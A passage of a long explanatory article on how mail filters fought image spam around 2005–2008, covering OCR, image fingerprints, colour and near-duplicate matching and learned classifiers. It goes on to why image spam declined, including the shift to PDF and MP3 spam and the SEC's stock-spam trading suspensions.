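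*Classifying spam emails using agglomerative hierarchical clustering and a topic-based approach* (2024) extends the idea to the entire message. Its method renders the HTML body as an image and runs OCR on it, so the classifier receives only what appears on the screen. This recovers text from pictures and also removes filler that the spammer has hidden from the recipient, which OCR on the pictures alone would not remove. The method discards any message whose parts are in different languages, so an English advertisement with a Russian body would go unclassified.

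### A test on clean pictures

Fumera and colleagues ran the first careful test of this approach. They used 21,000 spam messages from their own mailboxes, 142,897 from SpamArchive, and legitimate mail from a published set of e-mails from the energy company Enron. They trained the classifier on earlier messages and tested it on later ones, because spam changes over time and a random split would have made the results look too good.

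The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word and adds the weights to give a score. Fumera and colleagues trained it only on typed text, to keep OCR errors out of its vocabulary. For each test message with a picture, they then gave it the typed text, the OCR text, or both. They extracted the OCR text with ABBYY FineReader, a commercial program, leaving nearly all its settings at their defaults.

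The table gives the share of image spam the classifier missed using 20,000 word features. The limit on false positives is the share of legitimate messages the filter may wrongly block.

| Spam collection | Limit on false positives | Typed text | Typed and OCR text | OCR text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own mailboxes | 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Own mailboxes | 3% | 14.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Own mailboxes | 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |
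| SpamArchive | 5% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| SpamArchive | 3% | 7.4% | 5.9% | 8.8% |
| SpamArchive | 1% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 22.9% |

The 1% rows matter most for a real filter. Even 1% is 25 times the rate that SpamAssassin's developers aimed for, though their filter also had many other checks. At that limit, reading the text in the pictures reduced the misses in the authors' own spam from 36.9% to 25.3%, and ignoring the typed text reduced them further to 19.0%. Ignoring the typed text probably helped because in many messages it was filler meant to look innocent, which lowered the combined score.

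Ignoring the typed text was not always better. In SpamArchive, at the looser limits, the classifier did worse with OCR text alone than with typed text alone. Many of these messages had an obvious sales pitch in the body as well as in the picture, which also explains why the classifier caught most of them without OCR. Fumera and colleagues concluded that neither way of using the OCR text was clearly better.

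The averages are fairly rough. The three test sets from the authors' own mailboxes contained only 85, 63 and 297 messages with pictures. In SpamArchive, results at the 1% limit varied between test sets with a standard deviation of 12 to 14 percentage points, more than the whole improvement from OCR. The improvement was also a net figure. In the authors' own mail at the 1% limit, averaged over several vocabulary sizes, switching from typed text to OCR text alone caught an additional 33% of all image spam but missed 8% that typed text had caught.

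To measure the effect of OCR errors, Fumera and colleagues transcribed the images in their own collection by hand and repeated the test. With the error-free text alone, the classifier missed 19.2%, against 19.0% with OCR. Errors sometimes helped slightly, because some of the misread words were financial terms that also occurred in Enron's legitimate mail. Reading them correctly made the spam look more like that mail.

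An important limit of the test is that none of the legitimate messages contained a picture, so adding OCR could not cause a false positive. Fumera and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it acceptable because people rarely send a whole message as a picture. The results therefore measure only the benefit of reading pictures, not how often the filter would block a colleague's screenshot or scanned letter.

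The pictures were also easy to read. Fumera and colleagues expected spammers to obscure their text eventually, perhaps with uneven backgrounds or the kind of distortion used in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They judged that this was "not of immediate concern". Their own collection ended in August 2005, and they obtained the SpamArchive data in January 2006, around the time the first lines and speckles appeared. The OCR software's near-perfect performance therefore applies to spam from before spammers tried to defeat OCR.

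### A test on distorted pictures

Biggio and colleagues, from the same research group, tested OCR against deliberate distortion a year later. They took 1,779 spam messages with pictures, received between July 2006 and February 2007, and replaced every picture with one of their own. The basic version was a stock advertisement in a font that gocr read easily, with several words from the keyword list. They then distorted it in three ways that they had seen in real spam:

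- random colours, with every pixel of the letters a random shade and the background made of short coloured strips
- shifted letters, moved up or down at random over a background of coloured shapes
- cuts, meaning thin lines in the background colour that break the letters apart

Each distortion came in ten strengths. Biggio and colleagues used the word error rate to find out which settings actually affected the OCR software, and set the maximum at a level where people could still read the text. They used the simple OCR plug-in because it neither cleans up the picture nor tolerates spelling errors, which let them see the effect of the distortion itself. (In the version they describe, one keyword was enough for the 3 points.)

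The plug-in caught every message when the picture was clean. Random colours quickly reduced its success, even at low strength. Cuts made little difference up to a strength of 80%, but detection fell sharply beyond that. At full strength, the plug-in caught nothing with either distortion, but it still caught about 66% of the messages with shifted letters. This is probably because shifting a letter leaves its shape intact, whereas random colours make the letter hard to separate from the background and cuts destroy its shape.

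SpamAssassin as a whole did much better than its plug-in. Using both its naive Bayes classifier and its network checks, such as lists of known spam-sending machines, it still caught between 75% and 90% of the messages, depending on the distortion. Its other rules relied on the messages' headers, typed text or origin, which distorting the picture did not change. Only the remaining 10% to 25% of messages depended on OCR.

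Biggio and colleagues also ran the filter on the original pictures, adding 253 messages that had more than one. The results depended on which other checks were on:

| SpamAssassin's other checks | Caught without OCR | Caught with OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rules only | 31.6% | 41.3% |
| Basic rules and network checks | 46.2% | 51.4% |
| Basic rules and naive Bayes | 70.3% | 78.4% |
| All of these | 80.8% | 86.8% |

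With all of SpamAssassin's other tests switched on, the OCR plug-in raised detection by 6 percentage points. It recognised about a quarter of the images, but SpamAssassin would have caught most of those messages without it. The plug-in still caught nearly a third of the spam that had been getting through, a useful gain given its short keyword list.

Surprisingly, the naive Bayes classifier more than doubled detection without reading any pictures. The spammers' filler and formatting evidently had enough in common for the classifier to learn.

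Administrators who used OCR on their own mail were sometimes more enthusiastic. Bowyer (2006) told a mailing list in October that FuzzyOcr was catching all of the current wave of image spam, with no false positives reported so far, but he had only just installed it and was describing one wave of spam on one system. FuzzyOcr also had approximate matching and picture cleaning, which the plug-in Biggio and colleagues tested lacked, so his report doesn't necessarily conflict with theirs. But years later Mertz found that FuzzyOcr with gocr could miss drug names in bold, unobscured type.

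Biggio and colleagues measured only how much spam the filter caught, so they too did not establish how often OCR would cause legitimate mail to be lost. They concluded that reading the text is mainly useful against phishing, in which a message pretends to be from a bank or other trusted sender. Distorted text would look suspicious in such a message, so the sender has to leave the text undistorted.

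OCR output can help identify spam even when the software misreads the text. In *Visual and OCR-Based Features for Detecting Image Spam* (2008), Gargiulo and Sansone observed that OCR software turns obscured text into strings full of symbols that seldom occur in normal writing. Their measurements included the ratio of symbols to ordinary characters and the longest run of symbols, and they trained a classifier on these instead of on the words. It correctly labelled 94.8% of 3,395 messages with pictures, but a program that called everything spam would have scored 95.6%, because 3,244 of the messages were spam. Adding measurements of the picture's texture raised the result to 97.0%. Low-quality scans also produce garbled text, and Gargiulo and Sansone left testing their method on legitimate scans to later work. In *Image spam filtering using textual and visual information* (2007), Fumera, Roli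 and Biggio likewise proposed combining OCR with a search for signs of obfuscation in the picture itself.

### The cost of reading every picture

OCR needs far more computation than matching words or looking up an address. Cosoi cited this and OCR's poor accuracy as reasons to compare pictures by their colours instead of reading their text. Bowyer was enthusiastic about OCR but wanted to move it out of SpamAssassin so that he could be more selective about which attachments to read.

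According to a 2019 figure from Mertz, his plug-in took about 0.8 seconds to read a full-screen picture packed with small text, which he called a worst case. At that rate, a mail server that received 250,000 image spams a day would need about 56 hours of processor time to read each day's images, or more than two processors running constantly.

A server can save time by reading a picture only when faster checks have not settled whether the message is spam. Fumera and colleagues and Biggio and colleagues both recommended this. If the other checks caught 80.8% of image spam, as in the test on real pictures, the server in the example would have to read about 48,000 pictures a day, which would take 11 hours. It would also have to read pictures in legitimate mail, since the other checks would have marked few of those messages as spam.

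FuzzyOcr worked roughly this way. By default it skipped any message that already had more than 10 points or fewer than −5, and stopped after 10 seconds. It could also store a fingerprint of each picture with its score, so it didn't have to read the same picture twice. Holler said these fingerprints dealt with up to 40% of image spam, depending on the mail, which suggests that many pictures still arrived in identical or nearly identical copies.

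To save processing, FuzzyOcr's default settings skipped pictures more than 800 pixels wide or high, so a spammer who had read the configuration file could avoid OCR by sending a picture slightly over that limit.

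## Filtering image spam by how it looks

A filter can also classify a picture without reading its text. Spammers who distorted their text to defeat OCR still sent huge numbers of copies of the same advertisement, and the copies looked alike because people had to be able to read them. A filter can check for that resemblance, general differences between advertisements and other pictures, or the distortion itself.

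These methods are usually much faster than OCR, but they can fail when spammers change how a picture looks or when a legitimate picture looks like spam.

### Exact fingerprints

The oldest method blocks any attachment whose fingerprint is on a list of known spam pictures. The filter computes the fingerprint with a hash function such as SHA-1, which turns a file of any length into 160 bits that all depend on every byte of the file.

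If a spammer changes one white pixel from 255 to 254 on the usual brightness scale, the new fingerprint differs from the old one in about 80 of its 160 bits, as it would for two unrelated pictures. The filter can therefore tell that the files differ, but not that they are nearly identical. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Spam Detection* (Sharmin, Di Troia and colleagues, 2022) notes that such changes can also affect OCR. A spammer can change the fingerprint without changing the picture by altering a comment stored in the file.

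Exact fingerprints almost never block a legitimate picture by accident, because two different files almost never have the same fingerprint. The main danger is that a legitimate picture gets onto the list. This could happen if a spammer attached a company's real logo as a separate file and the filter listed every attachment it found in spam.

### Comparing colours

To recognise altered copies, a filter needs a description that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. One such description is a colour histogram, which records the share of pixels of each colour but not their positions. Moving the text or adding a few dots hardly affects it.

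A standard way to compare two histograms is histogram intersection. If colour i covers a share aᵢ of one picture and bᵢ of the other, then

similarity = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + min(a₃, b₃) + …

The result is 1 if both pictures have the same colours in the same proportions and 0 if they have no colours in common. Here is an invented example with three colours, in which the known spam is an advertisement with blue text and a red headline:

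| Picture | White | Blue | Red | Similarity to the known spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known spam | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Copy with added speckles | 55% | 32% | 13% | 0.95 |
| Holiday photograph | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0.60 |
| Company newsletter | 62% | 28% | 10% | 0.98 |

A filter that blocks any image scoring above 0.9 would catch the speckled copy and deliver the photograph. It would also block the newsletter, which matches the known spam more closely than the speckled copy does. Cosoi gives a similar warning about comparing colours, because skin has the same colours in an explicit picture as in a holiday snapshot.

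The spammer can evade the filter by changing the colours. If the text becomes a slightly darker blue that the histogram counts as a separate colour, the similarity drops to 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, although the advertisement looks almost the same. Cosoi found that histogram intersection had trouble with changes to the foreground, and that noise in the picture's existing colours lowered the similarity between copies.

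His solution, Spam Image Distance, has two tolerances. Colours that differ by no more than δ count as the same colour, but they contribute to the match only if their amounts in the two pictures differ by less than Δ. In the example, with a suitable δ, both blues count as one colour and the pictures match again, since each blue covers 30% of its picture. A suitable Δ prevents the 30% of blue in the advertisement from matching the 70% in the photograph. If the spammer has cut the picture into pieces, the filter can combine their histograms, because the pieces' positions make no difference.

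Cosoi tested the method on BitDefender's collection of a few million spam images and reported that it detected 98.7% of them. Most of the images it missed were damaged files from which it could not extract a histogram. He did not consider this a serious problem because the recipient could not see these images either. That reasoning holds only if the filter can open every file that the recipient's mail program can, and some spammers damaged files on purpose.

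He also reported 0.03% false positives, but it is unclear what this figure measures, because he describes the collection as consisting of spam. He does not say whether the test pictures were separate from those in the filter's comparison database. If they overlapped, a high detection rate would not be surprising.

According to Cosoi, the method misses a readable picture only if it is entirely new, and new pictures appeared about once a day. A spammer therefore has to change the advertisement's design instead of just adding noise. But each new design gets through until someone adds it to the database. At the SpamThru group's theoretical top sending speed, a one-hour delay could let about 40 million messages through.

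Adding pictures automatically would shorten the delay but make the filter more likely to learn a company logo that spammers inserted, so Cosoi advised care over what it learns. With only one new picture a day, a person could check each addition, although this would give the spammer more time.

### Finding near-duplicates

In 2007, Wang, Josephson and colleagues, in *Filtering image spam with near-duplicate detection*, combined several ways of describing a picture. Their system first uses ordinary methods, such as spam traps, header checks and user reports, to identify a few copies of an advertisement. It then searches for similar pictures in other mail, using three filters:

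- **Colours:** a histogram with 64 colours.
- **Coarse layout:** 16 numbers that summarise a greyscale version of the picture, leaving out the fine detail.
- **Edge directions:** a histogram of the angles at which edges run, in steps of 10 degrees.

Each filter measures the distance between two pictures by adding up the differences between their numbers. For colour histograms, this distance is 2 × (1 − histogram intersection), so both measures rank pictures in the same order.

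The system also has to decide how close a picture must be to a known spam picture to count as a copy. Wang and colleagues set a separate limit for each spam picture, equal to its distance from the nearest of 100,000 legitimate pictures. A spam picture that looks like an ordinary photograph therefore matches only very close copies, while an unusual one matches a wider range. They based the limits on legitimate pictures because these change little over time, whereas spam changes constantly.

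The researchers tested the system on 1,071 spam pictures received between December 2006 and February 2007, which they had sorted by hand into 178 batches. The system was given one picture from a batch and had to find the others. They measured false positives on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

| Rule for blocking a picture | Spam found | Photographs wrongly matched, per million |
|---|---|---|
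| Colour filter matches | 84.7% | 866 |
| Layout filter matches | 82.3% | 239 |
| Edge filter matches | 81.6% | 636 |
| At least one filter matches | 96.1% | 1,734 |
| At least two filters match | 88.9% | 7 |
| All three filters match | 63.6% | 0 |

When two filters had to agree that an image was spam, there were almost no false positives, and the combination still caught more spam than any single filter. This worked because the filters rarely misclassified the same photograph.

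With this rule, the system found every remaining copy in batches where the spammer had varied only the size or the dots. Among the larger groups, it did worst on 240 pictures in which the spammer had changed the position, the font, and the colours of the text and background lines, finding 64% of them. To evade the system, a spammer therefore had to change several visible properties together, but a program could do this automatically.

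Near-duplicate detection also needs another method to catch the first copy. *On Robust Image Spam Filtering via Comprehensive Visual Modeling* (Shen, Deng and colleagues, 2015) describes this as the main weakness of near-duplicate detection, because it generally can't detect new kinds of image spam.

The low false positive rate applies only to photographs. Few people publish their private mail, so Wang and colleagues used pictures from photo-sharing websites, which they thought would represent the images people send. But business mail also contains charts, screenshots, newsletters and scanned letters, which look much more like advertisements than holiday photographs do. The reference collection consisted of photographs too, so the system had no examples to use in setting a safe distance for a newsletter. An administrator could reduce this problem by adding images of these other kinds to the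 collection.

The system's three filters together took less than 50 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary desktop processor of the time. At that rate, the mail server in the OCR example would need about three hours of processor time a day instead of 56. The three descriptions of a known spam picture took up only 476 bytes, so mail servers could easily share them.

### Learning what spam pictures have in common

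A classifier learns from many spam and legitimate pictures which properties distinguish them, so it may recognise an advertisement with a design that was not among them. Shen and colleagues say this is why most image spam filters used classifiers.

The quickest properties to measure are those of the file, such as its format, size and dimensions. In 2007 Mark Dredze and two colleagues built a fast classifier from nine simple features, including whether the file's real format matched its label. *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007), a presentation by the anti-spam company COMDOM Software, praised the researchers' attention to speed but objected that the classifier learned about "envelopes, not their content".

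The objection matters because a spammer can change an image file's properties with almost no effort while leaving the advertisement intact, for example by saving the picture in another format or adding a wide border. Shen and colleagues similarly observe that few filters rely on a single type of non-visual feature because spammers can easily fool filters that do.

Other classifiers measure the picture itself. In *Support Vector Machines for Image Spam Analysis* (2018), Chavda, Potika and colleagues used 38 features. Six described the file and its dimensions, most of the others described the colours, and the rest covered texture, edges and noise. Spam pictures are usually computer-generated, so they tend to have less variation in brightness and less noise than photographs. They also contain text, which produces many short, sharp edges.

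Chavda and colleagues trained a support vector machine on these features and tested it on two public collections. On 1,089 spam and 1,029 legitimate pictures collected by Dredze's group, it was correct 98% of the time and wrongly flagged 1% of the legitimate pictures. It did about as well with only 16 of the features. On the other collection, Image Spam Hunter, it was correct 97% of the time but flagged 5% of the legitimate pictures.

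These error rates are high for a mail filter, since 5% is 125 times the rate that SpamAssassin's developers aimed for. Wang and colleagues mention two earlier classifiers with the same problem. One caught about 85% of spam pictures but wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate ones, and the other caught 81% with about 1% false positives.

Sharmin and colleagues showed that a classifier can detect image spam from very little detail. They shrank the pictures in the Image Spam Hunter collection to 16 by 16 pixels, too small for anyone to read an advertisement, and a support vector machine still classified 97.5% of them correctly. It must have relied on the overall arrangement of light and colour, which is enough to tell a page of text from a photograph. But an invoice is also a page of text, so such a classifier could easily mistake one for spam unless its training collection included plenty of similar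 documents.

### Detecting the disguise

A filter can also look for the obfuscation itself, which was the danger Graham-Cumming had seen for spammers.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, proposed two measurements for detecting image spam by its appearance. The filter first converts the picture to pure black and white, as OCR software does. One measurement then checks for broken or merged characters, and the other checks for noise that interferes with characters.

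In clean print, the word STOCK consists of five separate black shapes, one per letter. If the spammer draws a thin white line through the middle, each letter breaks into at least two pieces and the word becomes ten or more shapes. A black line joins the letters into one wide shape, and speckles add many shapes too small to be letters. The filter can detect all of these changes without identifying the letters.

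Spammers distort text because OCR reads clean text easily, but the distortion may itself reveal that the picture is spam. To avoid both kinds of detection, the spammer has to confuse OCR while leaving the letters intact and the background clean. Shifting the letters up and down does this to some extent, but it fooled SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in less often than the other distortions did.

The legitimate pictures most at risk of being blocked are those with accidental damage. A fax or a poor scan may contain broken letters and specks, and text printed over a photograph may merge with the background. Biggio and colleagues ran what they called preliminary tests on spam images from their own collection, and did the same in a related paper, *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007). Tests on spam alone can measure how often a filter detects distortion,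 but not how often it would block a legitimate image such as a fax.

A filter can reduce this risk by treating distortion as one piece of evidence among several. In SpamAssassin, for example, a distortion detector could add a few points to a message's score, but not enough to reach the spam threshold by themselves. Those points might be enough to catch some of the distorted spam that the other checks missed when Biggio and colleagues tested the OCR plug-in.

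Fumera, Roli and Biggio, in *Improving Image Spam Filtering Using Image Text Features*, used their measurements of distortion as features in a general image classifier. Adding these to generic image features worked better than using the generic features alone on real spam and legitimate pictures from two collections. A combined classifier can also learn to give distortion less weight in some pictures, such as those that otherwise look like scanned pages, if its training data includes such scans.

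### Comparisons on the same pictures

Because the early tests used different collections, their results are hard to compare. A filter tested on photographs and easy spam will look better than an equally good one tested on newsletters and varied spam. Biggio, Fumera and Roli reviewed the methods proposed by then and tested some of them on the same public data in *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (2011). They treated image spam as one case of the wider problem of filtering images and other media when the sender is trying to evade the filter.

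Later researchers often used the Image Spam Hunter collection, which has 920 spam and 810 legitimate pictures after cleaning. Sharmin and colleagues list earlier results that rise from 89% to 97% accuracy, the lowest reported by the group that collected the pictures. Their best result was 99.0%, from a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from the pixels. They gave it each picture together with a version that showed only the edges.

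These high scores come from a collection whose spam dates from 2008 or earlier. *DeepCapture* (2020) reports that an earlier neural network could become significantly less accurate on image spam from a source it had not seen before. A high score on one collection may therefore depend partly on the habits of the spammers represented in it.

### Spam made to look like photographs

Researchers also made harder test pictures by disguising real spam. In *Image spam analysis and detection*, Stamp and Annadatha blended spam pictures with ordinary ones and reported that neither of their two detection methods could catch the blended pictures. Chavda and colleagues removed the background from spam pictures and placed the remaining text over ordinary pictures. This made the text easier to read than in the blended versions and the spam harder to detect.

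The classifier that had scored 97–98% on real spam was only 68% accurate on a set of 810 overlaid spam pictures and 810 legitimate ones. It wrongly flagged 38% of the legitimate pictures, which implies that it caught about 74% of the overlaid spam. Chavda and colleagues also had a program sort legitimate, ordinary spam and overlaid spam pictures into three groups by their features. One group contained 606 legitimate pictures, 648 overlaid ones and no ordinary spam, so by those features most of the overlaid spam was more like legitimate pictures than like the spam it came from.

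The neural network did better on the blended pictures, with 83.1% accuracy. On the overlaid ones it reached only 67.7%, no better than the older classifier, even though the network had trained on pictures of the same kind.

A spammer could therefore defeat these classifiers by putting the text over a photograph, which is easy to automate. The tests did not include OCR, however, and text that is easy for people to read may also be easy for software to read. The researchers also did not test whether people would respond to such an advertisement. Chavda and colleagues presented the pictures as a realistic example of what spammers might soon send, not as spam they had found in use.

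Combining appearance with OCR makes this kind of evasion harder, since the spammer has to defeat both. *VBSF* (Hossary and Tomasin, 2025) describes a filter that turns the whole e-mail into a picture, as the recipient would see it. OCR extracts the text for two text classifiers, while a neural network classifies the picture by its appearance. A final classifier combines the three results. The filter correctly classified 98.3% of a test set drawn from well-known e-mail collections, including some messages that Hossary and Tomasin had altered with spammers' tricks for hiding text.

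They report a false positive rate of 1.2% and a false negative rate of 0.5%. These figures and the accuracy add up to exactly 100%, so they appear to be shares of all messages. Only about half of the messages were legitimate, so the filter wrongly blocked about 2.3% of legitimate mail.

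## Why image spam declined and what replaced it

Image spam lost most of its share of all spam within about six months. Symantec estimated that share at nearly 52% at its peak in January 2007, and at an average of 37% in March, 27% in April and 14.5% in June. ITWeb's *Spammers are changing tack* (2007) quotes a Symantec figure of 8% for mid-July, the lowest up to then. Because the January figure is a peak, not a monthly average, the drop between January and March was probably less steep than it looks. The share also varied a lot in the short term, and *Symantec Releases May Spam Report* (2007) describes "a history of wild fluctuation".

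Spam as a whole stayed at about 65% of all mail from March to June, by Symantec's count. So image spam fell from about 24% of all mail to 9%, while other spam grew from 41% to 56%. Swidler (2007), of the mail-filtering company Postini, reported that spam volume in October 2007 was more than three and a half times its level in September 2006.

Other companies also saw a decline but disagreed about its size. Kaspersky's *Spam Evolution* gives image spam's share as 33% for January and 18.8% for June. In June, Redmond Channel Partner's *Image Attachments for Spam Decline* reported IronPort's estimate of 20%, down from 33% two months earlier. According to The Register's *Spammers dump images, switch to PDF files*, the share fell from nearly 60% at the start of the year to about 15% that summer. Silicon Republic's *Spam hits all-time high during Q3 2007* (2007) gives the security company Commtouch's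 figures of 30% in the first quarter and less than 5% in the third. Each company counted the mail it handled, and Kaspersky's contained fewer stock tips.

### Pictures on other people's websites

In March 2007 spammers began uploading their advertisements to free image-hosting sites and sending only a link, according to Kaspersky. Many mail programs downloaded the picture automatically when the recipient opened the message. Some spammers instead set the picture as the message's background, which certain programs also loaded automatically. In both cases the message had no attached picture for a filter to examine.

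This closely resembled the linked pictures of 2003, except that the web server now belonged to a legitimate company. People also shared holiday photographs on the hosting sites, so a filter could not treat the sites' addresses as a sign of spam. An IronPort product manager told Redmond Channel Partner that the method went from almost nothing to about 5% of spam within weeks. Kaspersky called the method unsuccessful. It did not grow much further, perhaps because some mail programs blocked remote pictures.

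### PDF files

PDF spam appeared in May or June 2007. The email body was usually empty, and the advertisement was in the attached PDF. *New mutation of PDF spam* (Van Horenbeeck, 2007) describes the early examples as professionally designed newsletters with graphs, each promoting one stock on the Frankfurt exchange. They had none of the speckles or crooked letters of image spam. Spammers did not need these because many filters ignored PDFs, according to Kaspersky's *Spam evolution* for April to June 2007. Companies could hardly block all PDFs, since their staff used them for ordinary business.

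In about a month, PDF spam went through changes that had taken image spam several years. Spammers soon replaced the typed text in the PDF with a picture of text. Liston (2007), in *Recent change in Stock-Spam Tactics (PDF and excel)*, presumed that they wanted to defeat programs that extract text from PDFs. Symantec reported that spammers targeted more than 30 million people with this version between 17 and 27 June. By early July, Van Horenbeeck was seeing PDFs whose page size varied between messages and whose text was distorted, making it harder for OCR to read.

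Estimates of the amount of PDF spam differed by a factor of ten. The Register reports that the security company MessageLabs put it at 30% of all spam, Symantec at 2–7% and McAfee at 2.6%. ITWeb's *Spam on the rise* (2007) reports that Symantec later recorded a sharp rise to nearly 20% in early August, then a fall to less than 1% by the end of the month. BitDefender (2007) placed the peak earlier, around 10 July, and Kaspersky, whose highest figure was close to 10%, thought the method had reached a dead end by the end of July. Several waves may have affected different companies' customers. All the sources agree that PDF spam lasted only a few months.

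### Spreadsheets and sound

In July a reader sent Liston an Excel file that promoted a stock. It seemed to target the German market and closely resembled the first PDFs. Spammers also tried ZIP archives and FDF files, which are related to PDFs and open in the same program. Symantec found that Excel and ZIP files remained rare.

The most unusual attempt came on 17 October 2007, when spammers began attaching MP3 files named after popular musicians. A recipient who opened one heard a flat voice recommending a company's shares. *MP3 Spam Scam Hits In-boxes* (Prince, 2007) gives Commtouch's estimate that these messages made up 7–10% of all spam over the following 18 hours. MessageLabs put the share at 1.25% and, according to Virus Bulletin's *The sound of spam* (2007), counted 15 million of the messages during October.

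No text classifier or OCR program could read these audio messages. Stewart, who had analysed SpamThru, told Prince that a filter could easily block every MP3 attachment, but that telling spam from a voicemail sent by a legitimate service would be harder. According to Kaspersky, the spammers varied the copies by rearranging pieces of speech and changing their speed, and kept the files very small, which together left the recordings barely understandable. *MP3 Spam Makes a Comeback* (Prince, 2009) describes a brief return two years later, with a heavily distorted five-second message that promoted a drug seller's web address.

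None of these formats replaced image spam for long. Symantec estimated that image spam made up 7% of all spam in September 2007. PDF spam had almost disappeared by then, yet spam made up 70% of mail. *Spam and the Housing Bust* (Prince, 2007) reported that attacks in ordinary text and HTML had taken their place. Kaspersky similarly found that about 70% of spam in 2007 was smaller than 10 kilobytes, and most of it consisted of a short text and a link.

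Kaspersky's *Spam evolution* (2007) for July to September reports that some spammers went back to replacing letters with symbols, a trick from 2003. Others finished a mailing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of two days, hoping to be done before filters could adapt. These messages had to be small, so spammers left out random filler and used few pictures. Better software and larger networks of infected computers had made it practical to send text spam faster than some filters could learn to recognise it.

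### Better filters

Companies that sold filters mostly credited filters with the decline. Kaspersky wrote that image spam had probably become less effective because many products could now examine attached pictures. Representatives of IronPort, MessageLabs and McAfee said much the same. The companies stood to gain from this explanation, and their accounts do not compare how much image spam their products caught before and after.

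The spammers' behaviour supports the view that filtering caused the decline. If pictures had stopped attracting buyers, spammers would have had little reason to put the same pictures in PDFs or on hosting sites. Moving them makes sense if attached GIFs and JPEGs no longer reached people. Kaspersky also reports that spammers revived animation in February 2007, with each fragment of the text at a different angle, but gave it up again because the result was so hard to read. This suggests that they were already struggling to find a distortion that defeated filters but left the text readable.

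Some of the improvement came from simply blocking images. A MessageLabs specialist quoted in The Register said that a number of large businesses had started to block all mail with image attachments. Such a rule needs no OCR or image analysis, but it also blocks every legitimate picture. Companies had apparently decided that they could do without pictures from outside, but they could not do without PDFs, which probably explains much of the format's appeal to spammers.

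### Operation Spamalot

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to make stock spam less profitable. On 8 March 2007, in Operation Spamalot, it suspended trading for at least ten trading days in the shares of 35 companies that spam had promoted. Thomsen (2007), in *Remarks at "Operation Spamalot" Press Conference*, explained that investors lacked accurate and adequate information about the companies, which did not have to file financial reports with the SEC. She expected the suspensions to make it harder for spammers to sell their shares. A spammer who still held the shares on 8 March would probably have missed the chance to sell while the spam was attracting buyers.

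In October the SEC (2007) published monthly counts of the spam complaints it had received online. The table shows these counts alongside the available estimates of image spam's share of all spam.

| Month | Image spam (Symantec) | Image spam (Kaspersky) | Complaints to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | – | – | 220,486 |
| December 2006 | – | – | 221,036 |
| January 2007 | nearly 52% (peak) | 33% | 163,522 |
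| February 2007 | – | – | 166,741 |
| March 2007 | 37% | 25.7% | 127,465 |
| April 2007 | 27% | 23% | 111,382 |
| May 2007 | 16% | 19.3% | 88,236 |
| June 2007 | 14.5% | 18.8% | 69,967 |
| July 2007 | 8% (mid-month) | – | 86,759 |
| August 2007 | 10% | – | 84,222 |
| September 2007 | 7% | – | 67,785 |

Complaints fell by 69% between December and September, and the SEC credited its initiative with a significant reduction in stock spam. The SEC quoted a Symantec report that also attributed a 30% drop to the suspensions. But Symantec was comparing the first half of 2007 with the second half of 2006, and the SEC did not act until more than two months into 2007.

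Complaints had already dropped by about a quarter in January, and about 35% of the decline up to September happened before March. Image spam also began to fall before March, although this is less certain because Symantec's figures varied widely from week to week. The suspensions may have sped up both declines, but they cannot have started them.

The number of complaints also depends on how much spam people see. Better filters reduce complaints even if spammers send as much as before, so it is impossible to tell from the counts alone how much of the effect came from the suspensions and how much from filters. The rise in July coincided with the wave of PDF stock tips, which many filters missed at first.

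In *The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 and stock spam emails*, Hu, McInish and Zeng (2009) measured stock spam and its effect on share prices, using a public collection of 41,135 messages from November 2004 to August 2007. Stock spam fell from an average of 51.1 messages a day before the suspensions to 7.6 afterwards, and the number of companies promoted each month fell from 27.8 to 7.2.

Before 8 March, a promoted share gained about 1.3% more than the market on the day its campaign peaked, and the value of shares traded was 260% above average. Hu and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in either after 8 March, but they had price data for only 35 campaigns after that date, compared with 640 before it. The change in returns between the two periods was small enough to be due to chance, while the evidence that the suspensions reduced trading in promoted shares is stronger.

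Their counts also suggest that stock spam had fallen before the SEC acted. The collection contains 9,634 messages from January to August 2006, or about 40 a day, and 1,533 from the same months of 2007. Even if all 1,533 had arrived in the 66 days before the suspensions, that would be only 23 a day, so stock spam in this collection must have dropped by at least 40% by then.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out changes in the collection. They also sorted the messages by their words, so the collection probably included few that carried the tip only in a picture. If so, part of the drop could be due to spammers switching from typed text to pictures.

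Kaspersky also found that spam about personal finance, most of it stock tips, fell from 13.3% of all spam in January to 3.7% in June. The causes it named included pressure from the authorities, better filters and a shortage of people who would still respond. In its review of the year, Kaspersky says such spam had started to increase again by autumn.

The suspensions probably made stock spam less profitable for a time, but they do not explain why its form changed. Most of the PDF spam that BitDefender saw promoted shares, as did the first Excel and MP3 spam, and all of it came after 8 March. Stock tips evidently still paid well enough for spammers to keep looking for new ways to deliver them.

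### Attachments that nobody opens

Unlike an attached picture, a PDF, spreadsheet or sound file had to be opened before the recipient could get its message. BitDefender thought that PDF spam declined because of this extra step and because people had become wary of attachments from strangers. Kaspersky gave the same reason for the failure of Excel and ZIP files.

Liston had expected this too, but his own check suggested otherwise. He looked up the shares promoted in the few PDFs left in his mailbox, and their prices seemed to have moved as much as those of shares promoted in earlier typed and image spam. He concluded that many investors were willing to open PDFs from strangers. But the sample was very small, and he described his earlier price monitoring as unscientific. The spammers' own purchases could also have moved the price of a rarely traded share.

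Recipients' unwillingness to open attachments may explain why the replacements did not last, but it cannot explain the decline of image spam, which they usually did not have to open. Filters may have mattered as much, even for PDFs. Kaspersky and BitDefender both reported that PDF spam soon declined, and Kaspersky also observed that filters were quickly able to detect it. A spammer whose response rate dropped might not have known whether people were deleting his messages or never receiving them.

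Better filtering is the most convincing explanation for the shift away from attached pictures. The SEC probably helped reduce stock-tip spam, and recipients' caution made it harder to replace pictures with other attachments. The available figures do not show exactly how much each factor contributed.

### Phishing with QR codes

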